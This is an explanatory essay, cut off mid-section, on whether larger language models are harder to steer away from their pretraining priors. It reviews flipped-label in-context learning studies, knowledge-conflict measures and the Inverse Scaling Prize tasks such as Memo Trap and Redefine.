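# Does larger scale make language models harder to steer away from their priors?

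## What priors and steering mean, and how resistance is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answer to a question can draw on what it learned from its training text or on what is in the prompt. Usually the two agree, or only one of them is relevant. To test which has more influence on the answer, researchers write prompts that contradict the training text. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that state "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. The prompt supports the answer London, while the training text of any modern model pairs Poland with Warsaw many times.

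A model's *prior* is the answer it would give from training alone, and how strongly it favours that answer. The *context* is everything in the prompt, including instructions, examples, documents and statements. An *override* happens when the model gives the answer the context calls for even though its prior favours another. In the Polish case, answering London instead of Warsaw is an override. Steering a model here means wording the prompt to produce overrides.

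Researchers also use "steering" to mean changing the numbers inside a network while it runs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of steering by taking the average difference between the network's internal activity on two contrasting completions and adding a multiple of it back in. It defines steerability as the rate at which the model's preference between the completions changes as the multiple grows. This rate leaves out the model's starting preference. Separating starting preference from responsiveness is just as useful when steering with prompts.

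### Where a model's answers come from

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) a little better. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. The Polish prompt opens with a false sentence about a capital and then asks about that capital. A document like that is probably a puzzle, a piece of fiction or a page of errors, and "London" may well be its most likely continuation. A base model can therefore output "London" even when its weights store the fact that Warsaw is the capital.

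Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, often with worked examples. It turns a model that continues documents into one that responds to requests, and it can change how much weight the model gives both to its prior and to the prompt.

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user might list a few sentences and label all but the last "foo" or "bar" according to some pattern, and the model then labels the last one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, calls the setting few-shot when the prompt contains many examples (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction.

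A language model has different priors for different questions, and some are stronger than others. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) illustrates this with a prompt in which Harry hugs Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. The training text contains a lot about that pair, so one hug should not change the answer much. If Susie hugs Alia instead, the model has little besides the prompt to go on. Any measure of how strongly a model holds to its prior is therefore an average over questions, and it depends on which questions the experimenter picked.

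### Two meanings of scale

Scale can mean the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. A common approximation, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses, is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The same compute can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), this took the same compute as Gopher, which has four times as many parameters (280 billion) but was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

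Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for making the best use of a training budget, but developers often go far past it because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. Such a model could easily have a stronger prior about Warsaw than an older model several times its size. The safest comparisons are therefore between models in one family that share their training text and differ in parameter count. Even then, compute rises with parameter count when the number of tokens is fixed, so an experiment on that family alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

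### Three ways a prompt can oppose a prior

A prompt can *demonstrate* a rule that runs against the prior. With flipped labels, for example, the prompt lists film reviews in which the favourable ones are labelled "negative" and the unfavourable ones "positive", then gives a new review to label. The prompt doesn't state the reversal, so the model has to infer it from the examples. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used 16 examples per class in their standard set-up.

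A prompt can also *instruct* the model to depart from its prior. One example from Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, is "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog". A request to recite a famous proverb with a different last word is the same kind of instruction, and the prior there comes from wording the model has memorised.

A prompt can also *assert* something false, as the Polish one does. The assertion may be a bare sentence, a remark by the user or a whole document. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contain the answer to a question and replaced that answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. They use the term "knowledge conflict" for any case in which the context contradicts learned information.

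Grammar doesn't reliably indicate which of these is going on. "Remember that London is the capital of France" is phrased as a command, but its content is a false claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) include it among 19 ways of expressing a belief to a model.

The distinction matters because demonstrations and instructions should usually override a model's priors, while assertions should do so only in some cases. A user who swaps two labels has made no mistake about the world, since labels are a convention, and a user who asks for a pretence knows that it is one. Developers will want exceptions, for instance where an instruction asks for something harmful. Yu and colleagues point out that an assertion in a prompt may update a stale fact or carry false information planted by an attacker, and the context should prevail only in the first case.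 Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an example of a stale fact: Argentina's men were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with older training text needs to accept the new result from the prompt. To a model trained before the final, that correction and the claim about London look much alike. Both contradict a stored fact in a plain declarative sentence, and they can be told apart only by something outside the sentence, such as its source, its plausibility or the purpose of the conversation.

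A single "resistance" score would add together resistance to false claims and resistance to instructions. An increase in the first as a model grows may mean it is getting better at its job, while an increase in the second means it is getting worse.

### Push minus pull

A model does not simply pick an answer. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could output next, and converts the scores into probabilities. The *margin* for the context's answer is the logarithm of that answer's probability minus the logarithm of its rival's. The unit is the nat. A margin of zero means a tie, one nat means that the context's answer is about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and two nats means about seven times. The central relation is then

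margin = push from the context − pull of the prior.

For the Polish prompt, the pull is Warsaw's lead over London without the false sentence, and the push is the change in that lead that adding the false sentence causes. The relation is true by definition, but it is useful because the two terms can respond differently to model size.

Flipped labels need another method, because without the examples a base model may not predict a label at all. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write each prompt twice, once with the ordinary labels and once with the labels swapped, and measure the margin for the label that fits the examples. Let R be the part of the margin that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meaning of the words. The margin is R + P with the ordinary labels and R − P with the swapped ones, because the two parts then oppose each other. Half the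 sum of the two margins gives R, the push, and half their difference gives P, the pull.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show one small model and two versions of how a large one might turn out.

| Invented example | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the prior (nats) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Push from the context (nats) | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin for the context's answer (nats) | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
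| Probability of the context's answer, of the two | 38% | 73% | 27% |

Both large models have a prior three times as strong as the small model's. Model A is still easier to steer than the small model because its push grew by 3.5 nats and its pull by only 2. A stronger prior therefore doesn't always make a model harder to steer. The effect depends on whether the push or the pull grows more, measured in nats rather than percentages. Model B's push quadrupled while its pull tripled, but it follows the context less often than the small model because its pull started higher and so grew by more nats.

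Model B shows that "harder to steer" is ambiguous. The same sentence moves it four times as far as it moves the small model, so it is more responsive if we measure the shift, but more resistant if we measure the final output. An experimenter who records only the top answer will see no change until the margin crosses zero, so gradual changes in the strength of the prior and the effect of the sentence can look like a sudden new ability.

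### The measures

*Accuracy under flipped labels* measures how often the model's answers match the true labels after the labels on the prompt's examples have been swapped. Low accuracy therefore means that the model followed the prompt. On a two-way task, Wei and colleagues count accuracy below 50% as an override and accuracy above 50% as a failure to override. A model that scores 80% with ordinary labels would score 20% with all labels flipped if it reversed every answer. At around 50%, the examples may have cancelled the prior without replacing it, or the model may just be guessing. The measure reflects skill as well as steerability, because a model that cannot tell good reviews from bad ones cannot reliably give them flipped labels.

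The *memorised-answer rate* is the share of conflict prompts on which the model gives the stored answer, Warsaw in the example. Fouilhé and colleagues either let the model write up to ten tokens and search the output for either city, or compare the probabilities of the two cities, which rules out any third answer. The rate also depends on how many of the tested facts the model has stored. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a small model stores 20% of the facts in a test and a large one 80%, and that each gives the stored answer in half the conflicts where it has one. Their memorised-answer rates are 10% and 40%, though they treat conflicts identically. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also ask each question without the false sentence, as a baseline.

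The *context-following rate* deals with this by counting only answers that match either the prompt's claim or the stored fact, and taking the share that match the claim. If 100 prompts yield 30 answers of London, 20 of Warsaw and 50 of something else, the rate is 60%, while the memorised-answer rate is 20%. Longpre and colleagues use the complement, the memorization ratio, which is 40% here. Du, Wastl and colleagues obtain the rate from paired yes/no questions (is Paris the capital, is London the capital) and count an answer only if the model takes the same side both times, which guards against a general tendency to answer "no". They also drop every fact that the model gets wrong without the false claim. This filter is sensible, but it may make a larger model's rate slightly too high compared with a small model's. The larger model passes it on more facts, and the extra ones are likely to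 be obscure, with weaker priors that are easier to override.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, define the *logit shift* as a token's logit with the context in place minus its logit without it. If the prompt contains "The capital of Germany is Munich", they compute one shift for Munich and one for Berlin. The shift for Munich minus the shift for Berlin equals the push in the central relation, as long as each answer is a single token. One shift alone is harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Shifts also don't show which answer ends up more likely. If Berlin leads by five nats without the context, a push of two nats towards Munich still leaves Berlin ahead.

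Other measures compare whole distributions of answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues define a context's persuasion score as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's answers with and without that context. They average this score over many contexts to get the susceptibility of a question about a particular entity. Both scores measure how much the answers moved, but not whether they moved towards the context's claim. Nguyen and colleagues designed their targeted persuasion score to measure movement towards a chosen target.

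### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that larger models *anchor* more, meaning they hold to their priors more firmly. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. In its account, facts interfere with one another because they share the network's internal dimensions. More parameters reduce this interference, and more mentions of a fact in the training text strengthen its signal. A bigger network should therefore hold more facts, and hold each of them more clearly, which would strengthen the pull of its priors. Du, Wastl and colleagues speculate along the same lines.

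The rival hypothesis is that larger models *adapt* more to their prompts. In-context learning also comes from training, and it improves with size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that performance rises faster with size when the prompt includes examples than when it doesn't. A model that extracts more from its prompt should be more influenced by it, and so should more readily pick up a reversed rule or notice and follow an unusual instruction.

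Stated this way, one hypothesis is about push and the other is about pull, so both can be true. Kukreja and colleagues describe a similar pair of tendencies, one to reproduce whatever appeared in the prompt and another to suppress what conflicts with stored knowledge, and they take both to strengthen with size. The hypotheses conflict only over which grows faster. As models get larger, the context-following rate should fall if pull outgrows push, and accuracy under fully flipped labels should fall below half if push outgrows pull. There is no reason to expect the same result in every design, since 32 labelled examples and a single false sentence are very different amounts of push.

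## Demonstrations with reversed labels

Wei and colleagues published the best-known flipped-label experiment in March 2023. They tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT (tuned to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on computer code), and Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned variant, Flan-PaLM. The models sorted text from six datasets into two classes, judging, for instance, whether a film review was favourable, whether a comment was hate speech, or whether one sentence followed from another.

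Each prompt held 32 worked examples followed by one new item. Over successive runs, the researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all. Flipping half makes the labels random, which leaves no rule to learn. They always scored answers against the true labels, so a model that gave the flipped label every time would score 0%. They used 100 test items per dataset.

The clearest result came from text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, which scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with every example label flipped. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%, so its accuracy fell about five-sixths of the way to full reversal. The small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels rose, and often did not drop below 50% even when every label was flipped. Wei and colleagues concluded that small models rely on the ordinary meanings of "positive"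 and "negative", whereas large models can override them, even though they presumably have stronger priors. The researchers called this an emergent ability, meaning one that large models have and small models lack.

### Labels with no meaning

A flipped-label score reflects both how well a model works out a rule from examples and how well it applies that rule against the labels' usual meaning. To separate these abilities, Wei and colleagues ran a second version in which "foo" replaced "negative" and "bar" replaced "positive". Ordinary text doesn't associate "foo" with bad reviews, so the prior should have almost no effect, leaving the influence of the examples.

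Switching the labels to foo and bar lowered small models' accuracy much more than large models'. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed near chance, while PaLM-540B scored well above it. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both that task and hate speech detection, while the largest scored above 80% on both. But on film reviews, financial news and a couple of other datasets, even small models beat chance with few examples.

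The examples contain the same information in both versions, so comparing them shows how much the labels' usual meanings interfere. Models almost always did worse with reversed labels than with foo and bar. The gap was widest for mid-sized models, reaching 74 percentage points on film reviews for the InstructGPT model text-curie-001. That model could evidently learn an arbitrary rule from 32 examples, but it failed on the reversed version because the meanings of "positive" and "negative" biased its answers toward the usual labels. The smallest models often failed at both versions, and the largest lost less when the labels were reversed. As models improve, they seem to become able to learn a new labelling rule some time before they can learn one that contradicts the labels' meanings.

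The smallest Codex model did worse with the labels "foo" and "bar" when the prompt introduced its items with words like "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", while the largest was relatively unaffected. Wei and colleagues suggest that such words make a small model more likely to rely on what it already knows about the task, even when the labels are meaningless.

### How much of the trend is due to size

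The claim that overriding "emerges with scale" has less support than the number of models suggests. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as PaLM-62B, yet its accuracy fell only to about chance when all labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues classed all four GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved alike. That makes the claim partly circular. If a model counts as small because it doesn't override, finding that small models don't override tells us little about the effect of parameter count.

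GPT-3's result may be partly due to a lack of skill at the tasks. Even with ordinary labels, the 175-billion-parameter model scored at about chance on two of the datasets, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on them.

OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed a size order based on their names. Successive versions may also have differed in training data and methods. The drop from 90.3% to 22.5% is therefore good evidence that some models can override label meanings, but weak evidence that size is the reason.

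That leaves PaLM, whose three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) share their training data and procedure. With all labels flipped, accuracy in this family fell as low as 31%. Several hundred test items lie behind that average, so it is well below chance. PaLM therefore does support an effect of size, although three models make a short trend and training compute rose along with the parameter count. (The Flan-PaLM versions never got clearly below chance, so tuning matters as well.)

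In another of the paper's experiments, Wei and colleagues gave models lists of whole numbers, each labeled according to whether a weighted sum of its numbers exceeded a hidden threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. The PaLM models differed little from one another on lists of up to eight numbers, the longest that fit in PaLM's prompts. The researchers concluded that something other than size must account for the Codex result.

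Results also varied by dataset. On the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, every model, including the smallest, followed the flipped labels to some extent. The researchers had no explanation. One possibility is that models have weaker priors about "subjective" and "objective" than about "positive" and "negative", which makes those priors easier to override. In that case, the model size at which overriding begins would depend on the labels, and there would be no single threshold.

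A replication on models of known size gives the trend firmer support. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used Llama models of 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with 16 examples per prompt and 1,000 prompts per dataset. The small models' accuracy again stayed flat and was seldom worse than guessing, while the larger models' accuracy fell much further. This happened in both base and chat-tuned models.

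Shi and colleagues describe the same drop less favourably, saying that larger models are easily distracted by noise. They analyse a simplified network that can use r features of its input, where r stands in for model size. Errors in the example labels add roughly rσ²/M to the network's expected error, where σ² is the variance of the label errors and M is the number of examples. The added error grows with r because a network that uses more features has more ways for a wrong label to affect its answer.

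This explanation fits prompts in which a minority of labels are wrong. It is less convincing for a complete reversal, which is a consistent rule with no noise. The simplified network also learned from tasks in which every rule was as common as its opposite, so it had no prior in favour of ordinary labels to override.

### Small models move partway

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches a much stronger conclusion, that few-shot prompts cannot make small models flip their labels. The study tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight classification tasks. Prompts contained one, two, four or eight examples, with either correct or systematically swapped labels. The paper bases its conclusion on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero.

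The paper stresses that the semantic override rate is exactly zero across thousands of predictions, but its definition of the rate allows no other value. With exchanged labels, an answer counts as a semantic override only if it matches both the true label and the label that the examples call for. For a favourable review, the true label is POS and the exchanged examples call for NEG, so no answer can match both. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the reversal perfectly, ignored it completely or answered at random.

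The same paper also reports a more useful measure, the share of answers that match the exchanged label. With eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.6% on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, two sets of film reviews, which is close to chance. With correct examples, it labeled 93.7% and 92.5% of the reviews correctly. The reversed examples therefore removed the model's preference for the ordinary labels but did not make it follow the reversed rule.

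That is still a large effect for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it doesn't fit the idea that small models barely respond. The effect was still growing when the experiment stopped. One example with reversed labels lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. These figures don't show how far accuracy would have fallen with the 32 examples that Wei and colleagues used. Krishna Kumar recommends other methods for small models, such as symbol tuning (further training on arbitrary labels), but eight examples are too few to rule out prompting.

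On some other datasets, the model clearly favored its prior. AG News has four topic labels, so random guessing would match the exchanged label 25% of the time. The model matched it on only 20.8% of items and gave the true label on 43.9%. On a test of whether two questions are duplicates, reversed examples even raised accuracy, from 40.6% to 71.6%. The examples may have shown the model the kind of task and the answer format, but not the reversal.

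Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested even smaller models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. All seven models, each with about one billion parameters, got better at giving the flipped labels when the prompt included flipped examples. The tasks included sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, with up to 32 examples in the prompt. Three of the models were transformers, the usual design for language models, and the others used newer designs in whole or in part.

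This improvement does not necessarily mean that the models overrode their priors. Wang and colleagues marked answers against the flipped labels and compared each score with the score without examples. A competent model without examples gives the ordinary labels, so it starts well below chance on this measure. If its score rose from 20% to 45% (invented figures), the gain would be large, but most of its answers would still not match the flipped labels. The results are consistent with Krishna Kumar's near-chance figures if small models typically move about halfway towards the new rule.

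### More examples

A model that only partly follows reversed labels after 8 or 32 examples might follow them fully after more. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested this by measuring performance at every number of examples from zero up to the most that would fit in the prompt. A language model predicts every token from the tokens before it, so its prediction for the twentieth label in a prompt is also its prediction after nineteen examples. One pass through a long prompt therefore gives the whole learning curve.

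Kossen and colleagues used Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters and, like Wang and colleagues, marked answers against the flipped labels. Accuracy rose significantly above guessing. However, the models still predicted flipped labels with much less certainty than ordinary ones, and this gap levelled off as examples filled the prompt. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot remove the effect of label meanings learned in pretraining.

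They measured certainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads it evenly. The table gives the extra entropy under flipped labels at the longest prompt length. (For the four news topics, "flipping" means that each topic takes the name of the next.)

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.52 | 0.75 |
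| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Model size has no consistent effect on the gap between results with ordinary and reversed labels. On film reviews, the gap shrinks with size in the Llama 2 family and grows in the Falcon family. On news topics, it grows in both. A growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that a larger model is harder to steer away from its prior, because larger models are often more certain with ordinary labels, so their certainty can fall further when the labels are reversed. Still, these figures don't support the claim that the prior's influence simply fades as models get larger.

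Kossen and colleagues say their results contradict both of Wei and colleagues' main claims, that large models can override their priors and that small models don't change their predictions. They disagree about the first claim mostly because they define success differently. Wei and colleagues counted an override when most answers followed the flipped labels, while Kossen and colleagues asked whether a model could learn flipped labels as thoroughly as ordinary ones. Several large models apparently met the first standard but not the second. Kossen and colleagues' objection to the second claim is stronger. Probabilities can shift a good deal before the top answer changes, so a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that a small model has ignored the examples.

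They also tried telling the models in the prompt that negative means positive and positive means negative, or asking them to ignore all prior knowledge. Some of these instructions helped when there were few examples, but the benefit disappeared as more were added. With a full prompt, performance levelled off at the same level as without the instructions. On Llama 2 70B, the instructions had surprisingly little effect with any number of examples.

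Prompts in 2023 were shorter than later ones, so the levelling off may have occurred because they couldn't fit more examples. Agarwal and colleagues tested flipped labels with far longer prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) cites that paper as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that this is difficult in smaller models even with hundreds of examples. Both could be right if larger models need fewer examples.

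In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of task, with financial news and three exchanged labels. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned the exchanged labels, but it needed substantially more examples than for the paper's other tasks, in which it learned to answer questions as an assigned character would.

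Bigelow and colleagues fit their results with a formula that matches the push and pull of the previous section. After N examples,

log-odds of the demonstrated rule = −pull + γN^(1−α),

where γ is the strength of the evidence from the examples and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their value. The model is undecided when the two terms are equal, which happens at N = (pull/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples. If α were 0.5, doubling the pull would quadruple the number of examples needed. What matters for size is the ratio of pull to γ. A larger model with a stronger prior will still need fewer examples if it gets proportionally more out of each one.

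The formula predicted the flipped-label results closely, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. But it conflicts with the levelling off that Kossen and colleagues saw. In the formula, the effect of the examples grows without limit, though more and more slowly, so enough examples will overcome any prior. A gap that stays fixed suggests that the effect has a limit. The two studies used different models and prompt lengths, and neither study shows which account is correct in general.

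It is also unclear how newer large models would do. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer examples than the smaller models to take on an assigned character, but the study doesn't report a flipped-label test on it. There seem to be very few published flipped-label results for models from 2025 and 2026 with more than 12 billion parameters. The experiments described here also took the model's label immediately, without letting it reason in writing first. A current large model that could write down "the labels are swapped" before answering would quite likely do the task easily.

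### When the examples use the wrong words

Liu's experiments show that examples can strongly influence small models, even though these models have trouble with reversed labels. The experiments used six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and very easy tasks, such as completing "barks, fetches sticks:" with "dog" or "cat". Each prompt contained eight examples. When all eight were labeled "cat", the models were right about dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced.

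The difference was largest in the biggest model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with balanced examples and 0% with uniform labels. Liu writes that larger models show stronger fixation on the labels in the prompt. But five of the six models scored 0% or 1% with uniform labels, so Qwen3-8B had the largest difference because it did best on the balanced examples.

In another version, the examples used five different nonsense labels (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu interprets this as the models treating the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers.

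Two other results in the paper weaken that interpretation. Without any examples, "dog" also received no more than about 0.2% of the probability in a four-animal version of the task, presumably because little in such a short prompt calls for a one-word animal name. The nonsense labels therefore taught the model to fill the slot with nonsense, rather than displacing an answer it was about to give. Balanced examples with real labels, by contrast, raised "dog" to between 33% and 82%. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" 41% of its probability, while Pythia-1B gave it 3.5%. The labels in the prompt had a strong influence, but at least in the larger model they did not rule out other answers.

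Eight examples can thus have a very large effect on a small model when the pattern is as simple as "one of these words goes here". A reversal is harder to learn because the model has to connect each class with the other's usual label. Small models seem to learn the vocabulary and format of the examples well before they learn which label goes with which class. This would also explain why reversed examples improved accuracy on the duplicate-question task.

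A model's resistance to a new rule also depends on the order of the examples. In Liu's tests, placing one correct "dog" example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing the same example first had no effect. Kossen and colleagues found a milder effect in much larger models. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models leaned towards whichever rule came second.

### Learning a rule and accepting a claim

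To reverse its labels correctly, a model has to recognise that a favourable review is favourable. What it learned about reviews in training helps it do this, and only its habit of calling favourable reviews "positive" interferes. Wei and colleagues found evidence of this in a variant of the foo and bar test, where they replaced every word of the reviews and other items with a randomly chosen word. Even the largest models then fell to chance on almost every dataset, so they could not learn the new labels without understanding the text.

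Success with flipped labels therefore shows that a larger model can relearn a rule from examples, but not that it will believe something false. A model can answer "negative" to a glowing review while still classifying the review internally as positive. The claim that London is the capital of Poland, however, contradicts a fact the model has stored, and knowing more about Poland makes the claim easier to reject. Because better knowledge helps a model follow flipped labels but resist false statements, results for flipped labels cannot predict how larger models respond to false statements.

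## Instructions that contradict memorised text

A request to treat π as 462 for one question makes no false claim. If larger models do worse on such requests, the reason cannot be that they are better at spotting falsehoods. These requests should therefore give clearer evidence of anchoring than false statements do.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known tasks of this kind come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022. It offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

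Each entry consisted of at least 300 prompts with their correct answers. Entrants submitted results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the organisers then ran the same prompts on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which guarded against tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Across all model families, training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations. McKenzie and colleagues call a model "larger" if it had more training compute, whether from more parameters or more text.

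The contest asked for tasks that show inverse scaling, so the 11 winners are evidence that such tasks exist but not of how common they are. All 11 won third prizes, and the organisers gave no first or second prize, partly because many tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in practice.

McKenzie and colleagues grouped the winning tasks by likely cause. They attributed four to a "strong prior", meaning that the prompt conflicts with the pretraining text and larger models seem to rely more on that text. Crowd workers answered a sample of at least 50 items from each of these four tasks and agreed with the official answers every time, so people understood the instructions. In one of the four, Prompt Injection, later text in the prompt swayed larger models more, which is the opposite of anchoring to a prior.

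### Three tests of a strong prior

The other three tasks (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Redefine) offer a choice of two completions. The one to which the model assigns the higher probability, given the prompt, counts as its answer, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

In Resisting Correction, the model has to copy a sentence exactly. The prompt begins with "Repeat the input", shows a few sentences with correct copies, and then gives a sentence with something odd in it, such as a spelling mistake or a famous quotation with one word changed. In one item the sentence is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the prompt breaks off after the copy has reached "follow". The right continuation is "prios", but a model that corrects the spelling will write "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often.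 Accuracy rose again at the largest sizes in several model families, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest. Accuracy declined more steeply in some families tuned to follow instructions.

Memo Trap tests whether a model can write a changed version of a well-known phrase when instructed to. One prompt reads: "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose "heavy" over "fonder". Most model families got steadily worse with size. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues received that result privately and did not know how much compute GPT-4 had used, so they could not place it on the scaling curve.

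They also point out a weakness in Memo Trap. A model that prefers "fonder" might be starting a longer ending that finishes with "heavy". They suggest ending each option with a full stop to rule this out.

The Redefine task gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. One prompt says "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. Other items tell the model to treat a number as text, without computing anything, and ask for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1. The scaling curves were noisy, but the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. All the smallest models scored above chance, while the largest scored at or below chance in more than half of the families.

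In each of these examples, the right answer is in the prompt. "Prios" and "heavy" appear there word for word, 462 starts with 4, and 998 starts with 9. A small model that tends to repeat what it has just read could score well without understanding the instruction, and Liu's experiments with uniform labels showed how readily small models copy. Scores may therefore fall with size partly because larger models copy less blindly, rather than because they are worse at following instructions.

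A test with computer code largely avoids this problem. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts that swap two of Python's built-in functions with the line `len, print = print, len`. The model then has to complete a function that prints the length of x, for which the correct code is now `len(print(x))`. Models of all sizes tended to fail, preferring the usual `print(len(x))`, and some model families became more confident in the wrong answer as they grew. This is better evidence of a strengthening prior, because both answers use the same two words from the prompt, so small models could not score well just by copying.

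### PaLM and the U-shaped curve

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested PaLM models on all 11 of the contest's winning tasks. The largest PaLM model used almost five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again (U-shaped scaling). Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and performance on the last one improved throughout.

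The table gives PaLM's accuracy on the three tasks, in percent.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |

Performance on Redefine falls with each increase in model size. Wei, Kim and colleagues classify the other two tasks as U-shaped, but McKenzie and colleagues object that the largest PaLM model still does worse on both than the smallest. The largest model is also still below chance on Memo Trap.

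The smallest model's 92.6% on Resisting Correction shows that it could copy successfully, but its 54.6% on Memo Trap is barely better than guessing. The later fall to 31% on Memo Trap therefore does not mean that larger models lost an ability the small one had. More likely, the small model had a weak prior for many of the quotes and also responded weakly to the instruction. By 8 billion parameters, the prior had strengthened more than the response to the instruction.

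The four PaLM models also differ in how much text they were trained on, which makes it a problem to treat them as a single series. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. Between the smallest model and the next, parameters increase eightfold but compute increases about 150-fold. Most of the fall in accuracy on Memo Trap and all of the fall on Resisting Correction occur at that step. Among the three models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy rises with size on Resisting Correction, dips slightly and then rises on Memo Trap, and keeps falling only on Redefine. PaLM is therefore weaker evidence that extra parameters cause anchoring than it appears to be from the full table.

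The amount of training text seems to matter in its own right. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training, up to 400 billion tokens, so the amount of text grew while each model's number of parameters stayed fixed. On Memo Trap and Redefine, accuracy tended to rise throughout training in smaller models, but rose and then fell in larger ones. More text can therefore make a model worse at these tasks, but apparently only if the model is large enough to absorb it.

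### One example, or written-out reasoning

Wei, Kim and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. In the first, they put one solved example, drawn at random from the same task, before the question. In the second, called chain-of-thought prompting, the example also spelled out the reasoning behind its answer, so that the model would write out its own reasoning before answering.

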